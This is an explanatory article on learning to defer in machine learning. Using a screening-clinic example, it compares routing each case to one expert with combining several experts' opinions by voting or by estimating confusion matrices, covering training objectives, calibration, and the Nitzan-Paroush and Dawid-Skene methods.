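# Routing Each Case to One Expert versus Combining Several Experts' Opinions

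## What is the difference between routing a case and combining opinions?

Some automated systems answer most cases themselves and hand the rest to someone else. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation on online platforms, where an algorithm filters posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. In the general technique, called *learning to defer*, the system learns from past cases which ones to answer itself and which to hand to an expert, who can be a person or another model.

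A system with one expert only has to decide whether to ask. Once there are several, it also has to decide how many of them to ask. It can pick the one who seems best suited to the case and take that answer, which is *routing*. Or it can ask several and merge their answers into a single decision, which is *combining*. Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *PLACO*, divide the literature on teams of humans and machines along much the same line, into deferral methods and combination methods. They prefer combination where people are expensive and also make mistakes, because deferral relies on an expert who is right with high probability. (Their combination methods also merge in the model's own output, which is a separate matter from how many people to ask.)

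### A clinic with one model and three readers

Suppose a screening clinic takes images of people who have no symptoms and must label each image either "recall", which brings the person back for more tests, or "clear". The clinic has a model, the *classifier*, that can label any image without help. It also employs three readers, A, B and C, who are the *experts*.

The *router* is the part of the system that chooses who labels each image. In the simplest version, it is a function that maps each image to a number, 0 for the classifier and 1, 2 or 3 for one of the readers. It has to choose before any reader has opened the image, so it uses only the image and the readers' past record. If the clinic asks several readers about the same image, those readers form a *committee*, and an *aggregation rule* turns their labels into one decision. The most familiar rule is a majority vote, but others give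 some readers more weight. The *consultation fee* is what the clinic gives up for each reading, whether in salary, in delay or, if the reader is a machine, in computing time.

In standard routing, the clinic also adopts the chosen reader's label as it stands. This is restrictive, because consulting a reader and adopting the reader's label could be separate decisions. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows day-to-day changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts look poor, but they become useful once someone subtracts the bias. Similarly, if a reader recalls far too many healthy people, a "recall" from that reader means little, but a "clear" is strong evidence that the person is healthy.

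### What a case costs under each design

When the router sends an image to reader *j*, the clinic pays for that reader's error, if there is one, plus one fee:

$$C_{\text{route}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[m_j \neq y] + \beta_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the reader's label and $y$ is the true one. The bracketed term is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, $\alpha$ is the penalty for a wrong decision, and $\beta_j$ is the reader's fee. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives this as one natural way to write the cost of deferring, and allows $\alpha$ to differ between experts. If the classifier answers, the clinic bears the classifier's error but pays no fee.

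Nobody knows the true label when the image arrives, so the router has to use expected costs. The expected cost of asking reader *j* is $\alpha$ times the chance that *j* is wrong on this image, plus the fee. A reader's *competence* on a case is the chance that the reader is right. Asking is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the cost of errors by more than the fee.

For a committee $S$ with aggregation rule $A$, the clinic pays for the error of the merged answer, plus everybody's fee:

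$$C_{\text{combine}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[A(m_S) \neq y] + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j$$

When opinions are combined, the other readers can outvote one reader's mistake, but each extra reading adds a fee whether or not it changes the decision.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the two expressions. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 100 units, although a real clinic would assign different penalties to a missed cancer and a needless recall. For one kind of image, suppose the model is right 85% of the time, reader A 90%, and readers B and C 80% each.

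| What the clinic does | Chance of a wrong label | Expected cost if a reading costs 4 | Expected cost if a reading costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model alone | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Routes to A | 10% | 14 | 11 |
| Majority vote of A, B and C, whose errors are independent | 7.2% | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| Majority vote, where B and C always err on the same images | 20% | 32 | 23 |
| Majority vote, where no two readers ever err on the same image | 0% | 12 | 3 |

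With independent errors, the vote is 2.8 percentage points more accurate than A. That gain is worth 2.8 units but requires two extra readings, so the vote is cheaper only when a reading costs less than 1.4 units. In the last two rows, each reader is as accurate as before, and only the overlap between their errors changes. If B and C share all their errors, they outvote A whenever A disagrees with them, so the clinic pays three fees for B's opinion, and the vote is worse than A alone however low the fee. If no two readers are ever wrong about the same image, the vote is always right and beats A even at the higher fee.

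Some formulas for a committee's cost do not take this into account. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that hand each case to the *k* most cost-effective experts. When *k* is fixed, the training objective adds up the chosen experts' individual errors and fees and ignores the error of their merged answer. On the clinic's numbers, with a fee of 4, the sum for the three readers together is 62, of which 50 comes from their separate error rates and 12 from the fees. The sum is the same in all three voting rows, although the true cost runs from 12 to 32. The paper proves that under such an objective the best committee of size *k* is always the *k* experts with the lowest individual costs, whether or not they repeat one another's mistakes. The paper uses this objective because a cost that splits into one term per expert is much easier to train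 on than one that depends on the whole set. For committees whose size varies, it switches to an objective that adds the error of the set, such as the error of its majority vote, to a penalty that grows with the total fees.

### What each design needs to know

Routing requires an estimate of which expert is best on the case at hand. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this, and so is the classifier's own uncertainty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a melanoma detection model that has learned that it does badly on tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at these tumours, the model should still answer, despite its uncertainty. The clinic's router therefore has to compare how well the model and the doctor are likely to do on each image.

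*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) shows how much this can matter, using artificial data designed to bring out the effect. The data had 1,000 cases in three clusters. A simple classifier could learn the first cluster. One expert was always right on the second, another was always right on the third, and each guessed elsewhere. An older crowdsourcing method, which gives each expert a single reliability score, reached 67% accuracy, the same as a classifier alone. A method that modelled each expert's errors separately reached about 83%. The paper's proposed system, which learns a weight for every expert on every case, made no errors on the test cases. Restricting it to one expert per case, drawn at random in proportion to those weights, lowered accuracy to 91%, because a few cases that the classifier could have handled went to an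 expert who was guessing.

The clinic can combine its readers' opinions by majority vote without knowing anything about them, but it can't tell whether the vote will beat A unless it knows how their errors relate. With the same three competences, the vote's error rate in the table above was 0%, 7.2% or 20%, depending on *error correlation*, the tendency of experts to be wrong on the same cases.

The overlap between readers' errors is harder to learn than each reader's competence. The clinic can estimate how good A is on some kind of image from images that A has read and whose true label later became known. To estimate how A's errors overlap with B's, it needs such images that both have read, and enough of them for both to have made some mistakes. The number of pairs to estimate also grows quickly, from three with three readers to 190 with twenty.

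Many methods simply assume that experts' errors are independent. The system that Mallela and colleagues built is one example, and it shows how routing and combining can share components. It uses past labelled cases to estimate how often each person gives each label for each true class. For a new case, it uses these estimates and the model's probabilities to predict each person's answer, and uses the predictions to choose an inexpensive subset of people. It then asks only those people for their answers and combines them with the model's output by multiplying probabilities. This multiplication is exact only if the errors of the people and the model are independent given the true label.

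Experts with similar training are unlikely to meet that condition, and language models often fail it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), which covers groups of language models that determine how a forecast question turned out, cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that such models often agree on a wrong answer. Agreement among three models may therefore be little better evidence than one model's answer.

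### One expert, a fixed committee or a varying one

There are three designs to compare. In the first, the router picks at most one expert for each case and the system adopts that expert's answer. In a *fixed committee*, every case the classifier passes on goes to the same number of experts, though not necessarily to the same people. For example, a clinic that always wants two readings may choose readers A and B for one image and A and C for the next. In *adaptive consultation*, the number of experts also varies from case to case. A clear image might go to one reader or none, and an unclear one to all three.

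Medicine has long used committees for its harder decisions. On hospital tumour boards, radiologists, pathologists, oncologists and surgeons discuss cancer patients' cases, and each contributes something the others lack. Montreuil and colleagues use these boards to argue that a single expert is often not enough. But tumour board members see different evidence and talk to each other, whereas the clinic's three readers look at the same image and answer a narrow question separately. The case for several opinions is stronger when they draw on different information.

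The choice also depends on whether consulting more experts adds expense or delay. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) remark that picking one expert makes sense when each query has its own expense, such as a consulting fee. In other settings, the main drawback of deferring is the delay, and asking more experts adds almost nothing to it because the system can message several at once. For those settings, Verma et al. propose a method that picks a group of experts whose size varies by case, large enough to include the best expert with a probability that the designer sets in advance.

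In theory, adaptive consultation performs at least as well as the other two designs, because a system that can consult any number of experts, including just one, can always copy the best fixed design. This assumes that the system knows how competent each expert is and how their errors correlate. In practice, it has to estimate both from limited data, and each extra choice is another chance to make a mistake. Consulting more experts does not guarantee a better answer either. Mallela and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues in which accuracy did not rise steadily as people joined the team.

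### From abstaining to committees

The idea grew out of machines that could decline to answer. C. K. Chow analysed them in papers of 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, if an error carries a loss of 1 and a refusal always carries a loss of *c*, the machine should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident, so when *c* is 0.1 it needs to be 90% sure. Madras and colleagues also took into account the person who handles the refused cases. They introduced the term learning to defer, and proved that the older kind of abstention is the special case in which that person has the same expected loss on every case. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag gave the one-expert problem its first *consistent* training objective for any number of labels, meaning a smooth substitute for the true loss that leads to the same decisions when minimised. Keswani and colleagues moved to several experts a year later. Their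 system could choose one or more of them, merged the answers by a weighted vote, and allowed both a cap on the committee's size and a charge for each consultation. Verma and colleagues then found consistent objectives for routing among several experts, and Mao and colleagues proved stronger guarantees, which apply to the limited families of models that people actually train. In work on the top *k* experts, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Montreuil and colleagues extended such guarantees to sets of experts. The 2021 system could already choose committees, so their claim to have the first framework of its kind is too strong, but that system had no proof of consistency for sets, and the newer one needs training only once to serve every value of *k*.

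## How does a system pick the one expert to ask?

If a router knew how likely the classifier and each expert were to be right on a case, picking one of them would be easy. Verma and colleagues derive the optimal rule for the simplest setting, in which all errors are equally bad and nobody charges a fee. The classifier keeps the case if its best guess is more likely to be right than any expert's answer. Otherwise the case goes to the expert with the highest competence:

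$$r^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \max_k P(y=k \mid x) > \max_j P(m_j = y \mid x) \\ \arg\max_j P(m_j = y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the case, $y$ its true label, $m_j$ the answer of expert $j$, and 0 means that the classifier answers. To account for fees, the router subtracts $\beta_j/\alpha$, the fee divided by the penalty for an error, from each expert's competence before comparing them. With the clinic's penalty of 100 and a fee of 4, a reader is worth asking only if they are more than 4 percentage points better than the model.

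The rule depends on each expert's competence but not on how the experts' errors overlap. For example, suppose the clinic's images come in four kinds, again with invented numbers.

| Kind of image | Share of images | Model | A | B | C | Who answers if readings are free | Who answers if a reading costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 96% | 90% | 80% | 80% | Model | Model |
| Dense tissue | 20% | 85% | 90% | 80% | 80% | A | A |
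| Tiny calcium deposits | 10% | 70% | 75% | 92% | 70% | B | B |
| Scars from surgery | 10% | 82% | 80% | 78% | 85% | C | Model |

When readings are free, the clinic labels 93.3% of images correctly, compared with 89.8% for the model alone and 87.5% for reader A alone. Reader C is the weakest overall, at 79.5%, but is the right person to ask about scars. When a reading costs 4 units, C's three-point advantage over the model on scar images no longer justifies the cost, so the model labels those images instead and overall accuracy falls to 93.0%. The clinic then pays for readings on 30% of its images, and its expected cost is 8.2 units per image, compared with 10.2 for the model alone.

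### Learning competence from past answers

The router has no such table, so it has to estimate competence from past cases. In the standard method, a neural network looks at an image and produces one score for each label and one for each expert, which makes five scores for the clinic. Training raises the scores of the true label and of every reader who got that image right. If the highest score on a new image belongs to a label, the classifier answers with that label, and if it belongs to a reader, the image goes to that reader. The clinic doesn't have to identify the four kinds of image, because the network can learn which features go with a reader's successes.

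Training a router normally requires every expert to answer every training case, which is a lot of work. Some routers learn while in use instead. In the online setting that Montreuil and colleagues study, the system may see the true outcome of every case, but it sees an expert's answer only if it consults that expert. It can then update the classifier's record with every case, but it can't tell whether a reader it has stopped asking has improved.

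The scores also have to become probabilities, and there are two common ways to do this. *Softmax* converts all the scores into shares that add up to one. Competences don't add up to one, since three readers can each be right 90% of the time, so the shares are scaled-down versions of them. If $p_j$ is the competence of expert $j$ and $t_j$ the corresponding share, then after ideal training

$$t_j = \frac{p_j}{1+\sum_i p_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_j = \frac{t_j}{1-\sum_i t_i}$$

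On a dense-tissue image, the three competences add up to 2.5, so A's share is 0.9/3.5, or 25.7%. B and C get 22.9% each, and the two labels split the remaining 28.6%. Dividing A's share by the labels' combined share gives the correct competence of 90%. If training leaves B's share 5 points too high and the labels' combined share 5 points too low, at 23.6%, A's estimated competence rises to 109%, even though A's own share is correct. C's estimate rises from 80% to 97%.

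The *one-vs-all* method avoids both problems by making a separate yes-or-no prediction for each expert, such as whether A will be right on this image. The estimated probability that expert $j$ will be right is $1/(1+e^{-g_j})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. It depends only on that expert's score $g_j$, so an error in B's score can't change the estimate for A.

Bad calibration does not always lead to a bad choice. All the softmax estimates share a denominator, so an error there doesn't change the order of the experts. Calibration matters more when experts charge fees, because a margin of 4 percentage points is hard to weigh against a fee if the estimates aren't real probabilities. It also matters if users want to know how far to trust the expert they have been sent to, or if the system uses the same estimates to pick a group of experts.

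Verma and colleagues tested whether errors spread in this way using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of their four simulated experts always guessed, and they raised the accuracy of the other three from 20% to 95% on half of the classes. As those three improved, the softmax router's estimate for the guesser mostly got worse, while the one-vs-all estimate stayed accurate. In another test, they filled the pool with 4 to 20 copies of one expert. The average gap between estimated and actual competence was about 2 percentage points for one-vs-all and 4.5 for softmax. The one-vs-all system was also more accurate with up to 12 experts, but softmax was more accurate with 20, despite its worse calibration.

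Their main comparison used skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech, with pools that grew from 2 to 10 simulated experts. For skin lesions, the first expert guessed among seven diagnoses. Later additions included a melanoma specialist who recognised 75% of melanomas, and the last two were experienced dermatologists with 80% accuracy. For the other two tasks, the researchers simulated the experts by corrupting human labels to varying degrees. The two methods performed about equally well on hate speech. On skin lesions and galaxies, the one-vs-all system never did worse than a classifier alone, but the softmax system sometimes did. One-vs-all had the lowest calibration error on all three tasks, which may be why it was more accurate.

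### Training a team and then using one member

Verma and colleagues also compared their routers with an earlier design from *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2022). It adapts the *mixture of experts*, an older technique in which several models divide up a task. An allocation system gives the classifier and each person a weight, and the weights add up to one. Each person puts all their probability on one label, while the classifier spreads its probability over all the labels. During training, the team's probability for a label is the weighted sum of its members' probabilities for that label. Training adjusts the classifier and the weights together to make the true label as probable as possible. In use, however, only the member with the largest weight answers.

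Verma and colleagues concluded that this design is inconsistent, meaning that even ideal training can produce the wrong decisions. Training finds weights that suit a blend of the members' opinions, but the system uses them to choose one member. Suppose that, on one kind of image, the classifier can only guess between two labels with 50% accuracy, while one reader is right 70% of the time. If the reader has weight $w$, the team gives the true label a probability of $w + (1-w)/2$ when the reader is right and $(1-w)/2$ when the reader is wrong. Training does best when these are 70% and 30%, which happens at $w = 0.4$. The classifier then has the larger weight, 0.6, so it answers, and the clinic gets 50% accuracy when it could have had 70%.

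The design can still work well in practice. Hemmer and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays that real radiologists had read for signs of airspace opacity, a cloudiness in the lungs. They formed four teams, each with a classifier and two radiologists. The classifier alone was right on 83% to 85% of images. Every team was more accurate than its better radiologist, but only by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

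In the team with the smallest improvement, the system chose the most accurate member for each group of images, but the better radiologist was nearly as accurate on all of them. The classifier was right on 97.7% of the images the system kept for it, and the better radiologist would have been right on 96.4% of them. The other radiologist was right on 98.8% of the images they received, and the better radiologist would have been right on 98.6%. Routing is worthwhile when the experts' strengths differ by more than this.

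### Why a larger pool can make the system worse

Under the optimal rule, adding an expert can never reduce accuracy, because the router can ignore the new expert. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that trained systems often get worse anyway. One of their tests used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds. Each simulated expert recognised five breeds with 88% accuracy and other dogs with 75%, and guessed on everything else. No two experts had the same five breeds, so each new expert added some knowledge. Yet as the pool grew from 4 experts to 20, the softmax system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0%, and the one-vs-all system's rose from 45.8% to 66.6%.

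According to Liu and colleagues, the cause is that the classifier stops learning to classify well, a failure known as *underfitting*. The training objective treats labels and experts as options that share one total, so the target for each label is its true probability divided by one plus the sum of the competences. Suppose an image has an 85% chance of needing a recall. With readers A, B and C, the targets for "recall" and "clear" are 24.3% and 4.3%. With twenty readers who are each right 80% of the time, they are 5.0% and 0.9%. The order is still correct, so a system with unlimited data would lose nothing, but the 70-point gap between the true probabilities has shrunk to about 4 points, and a real classifier easily confuses the two labels.

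*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) points out that softmax training also gives extra weight to cases that most experts get right. If six of eight experts are right on a case, it counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. These cases tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects the close decisions between the classifier and an expert.

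These explanations fit softmax better than one-vs-all. Liu and colleagues attribute the deterioration of both systems to the same flattening of targets, but one-vs-all scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, and it isn't clear why that system deteriorated so much more.

Nobody knows who the best expert is for each training case, which rules out the obvious remedy of comparing the classifier with only that expert. Liu and colleagues call this the *identifiability* problem, and it doesn't arise with a single expert. Using the expert the router currently ranks highest as a stand-in doesn't work either. If the top-ranked expert changes from someone who was right to someone who was wrong, the training objective jumps, and the usual training methods need it to change smoothly.

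Their solution is PiCCE, short for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". The true label is known during training, so for each case the system can ignore the experts who got it wrong. It then raises the score of only the remaining expert whom the router already rates highest. This replaces the sum of the competences with the chance that at least one expert is right, which can't exceed 100%. In the example, the targets for "recall" and "clear" then never fall below 42.5% and 7.5%, however many readers the clinic employs.

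PiCCE works with either kind of score. The table gives error rates for the smallest and largest pools that Liu and colleagues tried.

| Test | Experts in the pool | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dog experts | 4 → 20 | 42.7% → 48.0% | 42.1% → 41.3% | 45.8% → 66.6% | 42.4% → 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100, animal experts | 4 → 20 | 18.5% → 21.1% | 18.3% → 18.1% | 19.5% → 22.9% | 19.1% → 18.6% |
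| MiceBone, microscope images | 2 → 8 | 15.2% → 16.7% | 15.2% → 13.4% | 14.9% → 16.7% | 14.1% → 13.0% |
| Chaoyang, colon tissue | 2 → 8 | 1.3% → 3.4% | 1.2% → 2.0% | 1.5% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 1.0% |

The MiceBone result is the most convincing, because all eight experts were real annotators who had labelled the whole collection. The ordinary softmax system also became more dependent on the experts there, with the share of images it kept for its classifier falling from 61% to 44%, compared with 69% to 61% with PiCCE. The Chaoyang pool had only two real pathologists, and the rest were simulated. Chaoyang is also the only test in which the error rate still rose with PiCCE, though only in its softmax version.

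### The specialist who never gets asked

PiCCE has its own weakness, which Montreuil and colleagues describe as starvation. When two experts are both right on a training case, PiCCE with softmax raises the score of the expert that already scores higher and lowers the other's. A small early lead, perhaps from random starting values, can then grow until the other expert never gets a case.

A test designed to show how PiCCE can overlook a specialist used one generalist and one specialist. On 15% of cases, the specialist was right 75% of the time, while the generalist and the classifier were each right 60% of the time. The generalist was also right on most of the cases that the specialist got right, so few cases showed the specialist's advantage. PiCCE never chose the specialist. A system that estimated each expert's competence separately chose the specialist on 99% of the cases in that 15%,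 and its overall accuracy was 87.5%, against 84.3% for PiCCE.

This doesn't contradict the proof that PiCCE is consistent. Liu and colleagues assume that adding the best expert to any group increases the chance that at least one member is right more than adding any other expert would, and that assumption holds in this test. But the proof describes the best solution to the training problem, and training can get stuck before reaching it. So the overlap between experts' errors can determine whether a router learns the optimal rule, even though the rule itself doesn't depend on that overlap.

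Montreuil and colleagues propose training an ordinary softmax classifier for the labels alongside a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert. One-vs-all already made such estimates for the experts, but it also makes them for the labels, so it can rate "recall" at 70% and "clear" at 60% for the same image. In a CIFAR-10 test with 32 simulated experts, none of whom was right more than 70% of the time, the new system reached 91.9% accuracy, slightly above the 90.8% of a classifier working alone. One-vs-all reached 88.0%, PiCCE 85.9% and plain softmax 71.2%. The older methods asked these experts far too often, when a good router would rarely ask them.

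The new method's advantage was much smaller in a test with 20 human annotators, where it reached 96.1%, against 95.6% for one-vs-all and 95.3% for PiCCE. A typical annotator had labelled only about 200 of the 10,000 images, so the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically. A third test used five machine-learning models as experts on types of forest. The system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a separately trained classifier. But the system's own classifier would have reached 94.1% if it had answered every case, so asking the experts made the result worse.

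### A router that needs no training

All these routers need retraining when an expert joins, leaves or changes. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) avoids this by using *conformal prediction*, which turns a classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. The system first checks the classifier on cases with known labels and sets a threshold so that the set will contain the true label with a chosen probability, say 99%. If the set has only one label, as it usually does for a clear image, the classifier answers. If it has several, the system looks for the expert who is best at telling those labels apart.

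If a photograph could show a cat or a dog, for example, the system looks at each person's past answers on photographs of cats and dogs, ignoring any answer other than "cat" or "dog". It then asks the person whose remaining answers are most accurate. Bary and colleagues call this accuracy *segregativity*. Someone who confuses ships with lorries can still be the best person to ask about cats and dogs. A new expert can join once the system has enough of that person's past answers.

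On CIFAR-10 images with real human answers, the best configuration was right 99.57% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the classifier alone and 98.95% for always asking the most accurate person available for the image. Most of the improvement over 98.95% came from choosing people by segregativity, since sending the same uncertain images to the person with the best overall record gave 99.03%. The system also spread the work much more evenly, averaging about 4 images per person asked, compared with 49 when the best person was always asked. These results are slightly optimistic because they use whichever threshold gave the highest accuracy.

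The method also did worse than the best available expert when it had about 15 or fewer past answers per label from each person. And it assumes that a person is equally good at all images with the same label, which would make it a poor choice for the screening clinic. Because the clinic uses only two labels, every uncertain image leaves both "recall" and "clear" in the set. The router would then compare the readers' overall accuracy and send every such image to A, including the calcium deposits that B reads much better.

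### What speaks for asking only one expert

In the clinic's example, where each reading costs 4 units, routing costs an average of 1.2 units per image in fees. Sending the same images to all three readers would raise the average to 3.6 units, and the extra readings would have to prevent enough errors to justify the added cost.

It also leaves one person responsible for each decision that the classifier doesn't make. If the clinic misses a cancer, it knows whose reading it relied on and can give that reader feedback and correct the router's estimate of their competence. Montreuil and colleagues list unclear accountability among the risks when a model and a person share a decision. A router doesn't remove that risk entirely, because someone still has to answer for sending an image to the wrong reader.

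The best argument for routing, though, is that it lets a specialist decide alone. B is right about calcium deposits far more often than A or C, but they could outvote B if the majority decided. Hemmer and colleagues measured the benefit of specialisation with two simulated experts, each of which classified images from 90 of 100 classes perfectly. They kept both experts equally accurate and changed only which classes the second one classified perfectly. The team became more accurate as the two experts' sets of classes overlapped less.

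## How are several answers turned into one decision?

Suppose the clinic sends an image with calcium deposits to all three readers. B is right about 92% of such images, A about 75% and C about 70%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.3% of the time, so the clinic would pay for three readings and be right less often than if it had asked only B. The three answers contain enough information to do at least as well as B, but the majority vote loses some of it by counting them equally.

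A clinic that knows nothing about its readers can still use a majority vote. It only has to decide how to break ties and, if there are more than two labels, whether the winner needs over half the votes or just the most. Other rules can make better use of the same answers, but they require more information about the experts.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's three departments. If there are two options, each equally likely to be right, and the members' errors are independent, the most accurate rule is a weighted vote. A member who is right with probability $p$ gets the weight

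$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the option with more weight behind it wins. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with this result, which Shapley had also reached in 1979.

The formula comes from multiplying odds. On dense tissue, A is right nine times for every time A is wrong, so a "recall" from A multiplies the odds that the image needs a recall by nine. A "recall" from B multiplies them by four. When A's and B's errors are independent, the system can multiply these factors, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

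The table applies the rule to three kinds of image from the clinic, using natural logarithms and assuming independent errors.

| Kind of image | Weights of A, B and C | Best reader alone | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense tissue | 2.20, 1.39, 1.39 | 90% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Tiny calcium deposits | 1.10, 2.44, 0.85 | 92% | 89.3% | 92% |
| Scars from surgery | 1.39, 1.27, 1.73 | 85% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

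On dense tissue and scars, no reader outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always agrees with the majority. On calcium deposits, B outweighs A and C combined, so the weighted vote always follows B. The clinic could have sent the images of calcium deposits only to B, made the same decisions, and saved the fees for A and C.

Even weak members can be useful if their votes are weighted correctly. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a committee with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. An equal vote is right only 87.7% of the time, which is worse than relying on one of the best members alone. With the right weights, the two strong members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, which raises the accuracy to 92.7%.

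A member's weight depends only on that member's accuracy, so the clinic can calculate it once and use it in any committee. The accuracy estimates don't have to be exact. On dense tissue, if B and C are each right 80% of the time, A's accuracy could be anywhere between 50% and 94% without changing any decision. Errors matter more when the estimate is close to 0% or 100%. A reader who happened to be right on all 20 test images would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight, which would overrule any number of colleagues. An expert who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their answer counts as a vote for the other option.

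In screening, the two options are not equally likely. If only 1 image in 20 needs a recall, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the system has to add the logarithm of those odds, −2.94, to the score for "recall". Suppose A and B recall an image of dense tissue and C clears it. The chance that it needs a recall is then 32%, so the rule that makes the fewest errors would clear it. But if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as recalling a healthy person, the system also has to add 2.94 to the score. This cancels the first adjustment, so the clinic can compare the readers' weights alone.

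### Estimating accuracy without the true labels

This calculation also assumes that a reader is equally accurate on images that need a recall and images that don't. Burrell and Schoenebeck checked this assumption in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2023), using seven collections of real crowdworkers' answers to questions with two possible labels. They compared each worker's accuracy on the two labels. The typical gap ranged from 6.5 percentage points, for judging whether a sentence from a film review was positive, to 41 points, for spotting a certain kind of bird in photographs. In all seven, the gap was larger than chance would explain.

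A *confusion matrix* records these differences. Each row gives the probability of each answer the expert might give for one true label. In the clinic's case, one row gives the shares of sick people a reader recalls and clears, and the other gives the same shares for healthy people. The clinic can fill in the matrix by counting if it eventually learns the true labels, but often it doesn't, because nobody follows up on the people it has cleared.

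*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate experts' confusion matrices without knowing the true labels. It dealt with errors in patients' records, where the true answer might never be available. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, then alternates between estimating the confusion matrices from the current guess and using those matrices to improve the guess.

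Suppose A, B and C have all read the same 100 images, whose true labels nobody knows. The method can start by treating the majority's answers as true. The majority recalled 58 images and cleared 42. A recalled 47 of the 58 (81%) and 3 of the 42 (7%). B and C each recalled 53 of the 58 (91%) and 11 of the 42 (26%). These percentages are the first estimates of the readers' confusion matrices.

The next step recalculates the chance that each image needs a recall. Consider the 11 images that B and C recalled but A cleared. The method multiplies the overall share of each label by the probability of these three answers if that label is true:

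$$\text{recall: } 0.58 \times 0.19 \times 0.91 \times 0.91 \approx 0.092 \qquad \text{clear: } 0.42 \times 0.93 \times 0.26 \times 0.26 \approx 0.027$$

Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives a 77% chance that such an image needs a recall. The method then counts again, treating each of the 11 images as 0.77 of an image that needs a recall and 0.23 of one that doesn't. It repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

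| Who said "recall" | Images | Chance of needing a recall, at the start | After one round | After two rounds | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 37 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| A and one of the others | 10 | 100% | 86% | 84% | 66% |
| B and C, but not A | 11 | 100% | 77% | 70% | 40% |
| Only A | 3 | 0% | 18% | 21% | 10% |
| Only B or only C | 22 | 0% | 10% | 11% | 4% |
| Nobody | 17 | 0% | under 1% | 1% | under 1% |

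Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and here it takes many rounds to overturn the majority on the 11 images. In the final estimates, A recalls 89% of the images that need it and 14% of those that don't, while B and C each recall 92% of the images that need it and 38% of those that don't. The method attributes more false alarms to B and C because each often recalls an image that both colleagues clear, which A rarely does.

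The final matrices also give each reader's "recall" and "clear" answers different weights. A "recall" from B multiplies the odds that the image needs a recall by only 2.4, but a "clear" divides them by 7.3. The method can therefore still use the answers of a reader who recalls too many people. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) points out that it also gives no weight to people who answer without looking. If someone says "recall" 90% of the time whatever the image shows, that answer is equally likely whether or not the image needs a recall, so it has no effect on the result.

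The method still needs most of the experts to be better than chance. Swapping the two labels throughout, along with the matching rows of every matrix, fits the answers equally well, so the fit alone can't show which solution is right. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the right one. But as Passonneau and Carpenter note, the method can't recover the truth if too many people deliberately give wrong answers.

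Small samples can also produce extreme estimates. Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. With four labels, each expert's matrix has 12 separate probabilities to estimate, and some of the estimates came out at exactly 0 or 1. An estimate of 0 means that one expert's answer can rule out a label, whatever the other experts say. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) avoids this by starting each row of the matrix with the equivalent of about eight imaginary ratings that are 60% correct. With two labels, an expert who had been right on all ten known cases of one kind would then have an estimated accuracy of 82% on that kind, instead of 100%.

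Learning weights in this way is most useful when experts differ in quality. In simulations with independent errors, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that the learned weights beat an equal vote when some judges were better than others. When all the judges were strong, the learned weights came close to the highest possible accuracy, but an equal vote leaves little room for improvement in that case. On real data, the advantage can disappear once each case has many answers. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite work by Li and colleagues in which many advanced methods did no better than a majority vote on datasets that typically had five or more answers per case.

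### When experts make the same mistakes

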